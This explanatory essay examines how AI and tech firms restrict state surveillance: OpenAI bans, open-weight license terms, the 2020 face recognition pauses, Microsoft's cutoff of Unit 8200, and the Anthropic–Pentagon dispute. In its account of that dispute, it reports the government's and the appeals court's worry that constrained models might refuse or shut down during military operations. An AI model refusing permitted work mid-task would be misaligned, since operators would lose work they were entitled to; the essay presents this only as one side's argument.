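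Bans do not seem to discourage other users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people the company bans increasingly use several companies' models, and that one operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban. Sixteen months after the first case, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) again describes accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wanted help designing social media monitoring systems.

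The most useful result of these cases may be the information they reveal. An official who asks an American chatbot to tidy up his monthly report gives the company a description of his unit's staff, targets and methods. OpenAI matched such descriptions to fake accounts on X, YouTube and Bluesky, and publishing them warns the dissidents being targeted. This works only when users are careless, so the published cases can't show how common such use is.

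### Licenses on open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights can't close anyone's account, but it can attach conditions to the license, and some do. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 forbids espionage, military uses, and collecting sensitive personal information without the legally required rights and consents. BigScience, the research group that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, forbids using it to predict from someone's writing whether that person will commit a crime.

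Meta's clause on personal information seems to forbid police from collecting information about critics, but it permits this where the law gives them the right, and a police force can argue that its own country's law does. A developer can also change its policy, as Meta did in November 2024 when it opened Llama to American defense and security agencies.

Enforcing a license clause takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The developer must learn that a state is using the model, which runs on the state's own computers and sends the developer no usage data. It must then prove this use, bring a case in a court with power over that state, and get the state to obey the ruling. Meta's license sends disputes to California courts, where foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits. Even a developer that won could not delete the state's copy.

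Reuters reported one such breach in November 2024. Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said the use was unauthorized, and no lawsuit is known to have followed. No developer is known to have enforced a use restriction against any state.

Many of the models in these cases have licenses that don't restrict repressive use. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows any use, as Alibaba did with most sizes of Qwen2.5. YOLOv8's license requires some users to share their code but doesn't limit what they watch. Of the models named in OpenAI's reports on monitoring, only Llama came with conditions that a surveillance agency might break. If a developer tightened its license, such users would therefore probably switch to another free model without paying more.

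### Police sales of face recognition after 2020

Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced limits on selling face recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred American police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

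The companies gave up little business. Microsoft said at the time that it had no such sales to American police. Amazon had a few police customers, and the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using Rekognition. The main suppliers to American police were specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling. In 2023 Clearview told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. Nobody knows how many of those would otherwise have gone to Amazon, but police departments that wanted face recognition could still get it.

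In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric platform for the British government that would include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise, which covered only general-purpose software. The Amazon and Microsoft pledges covered only American police, so the companies could still sell to police elsewhere.

A pause by a few sellers can still help if it gives legislators time to act. Microsoft's pledge depended on that, but Congress did not pass a law in the years that followed. The pauses may have given some city governments a reason to hesitate. To show that the pauses reduced face searches, researchers would need to compare search counts from police departments that had used Amazon with counts from similar departments that had used another supplier.

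### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went further in 2025 by cutting off an existing customer. That August The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. The system collected calls from across Gaza and the West Bank, whether or not the unit suspected the callers. Intelligence agencies may lawfully tap suspects' phones, but recording an entire population seems hard to justify as necessary and proportionate.

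Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and reported no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review after the article. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft relied on its own business records for this finding because it does not read customers' data. Its terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but it enforced them in this case only after journalists found out what was on the servers.

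The Guardian reported that the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, had by then been moved out of the country, within days of the newspaper's first article. It also reported, citing intelligence sources, that Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, which Amazon did not confirm.

Moving the 8,000-terabyte archive would take about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits a second (an assumed speed). Storing it for a month would cost $160,000 at an assumed $20 per terabyte, so even paying two suppliers during the move would be a minor expense for an army. Rebuilding the software that searched the recordings may have taken longer, because Microsoft's AI services would not work the same way elsewhere. The cutoff probably caused some delay and engineering work. It would have prevented surveillance only if the unit failed to restore the system, and there is no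 public evidence of that.

The cutoff may still influence other customers, who now know that a large supplier might drop them. An intelligence agency could respond by avoiding mass surveillance or by keeping its archive on its own servers, where no company can cut off access.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a supplier's attempt to keep such limits led to a conflict with the government. Anthropic, Claude's developer, loosened its terms for national security work but continued to forbid lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals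 court's opinion.

The administration did much more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

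According to Lawfare, the government's lawyers argued that it could not trust Anthropic because undisclosed guardrails, built to carry out the company's private view of morality, might endanger troops and civilians. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. The serious democratic argument behind these objections is that Congress and the courts, not an unelected company, should set limits on an elected government.

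Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its lawyer also argued that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Congress requires agencies to consider such milder steps first. The government said it had needed to act quickly.

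The fear that a model will fail during an operation is a better argument against the limit on weapons than against the limit on surveillance, because a model that won't compile files on Americans is unlikely to leave soldiers stranded. The disagreement over surveillance is about whether the law is a sufficient limit. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, so a contract that allows any lawful use could allow a great deal of tracking. Anthropic's clause would have restricted that tracking, but it covered only Americans, not the foreign students and visa holders whose posts the government was already checking.

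The courts have split. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its use under the other law. The majority found it reasonable to worry that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

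The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government. No surveillance program is known to have stopped because of Anthropic's clause, and the department can still buy from a company that accepts its terms. In March it gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests it expected changing suppliers to take no longer than that. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will notice that when the department asks them for the same terms.

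Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.
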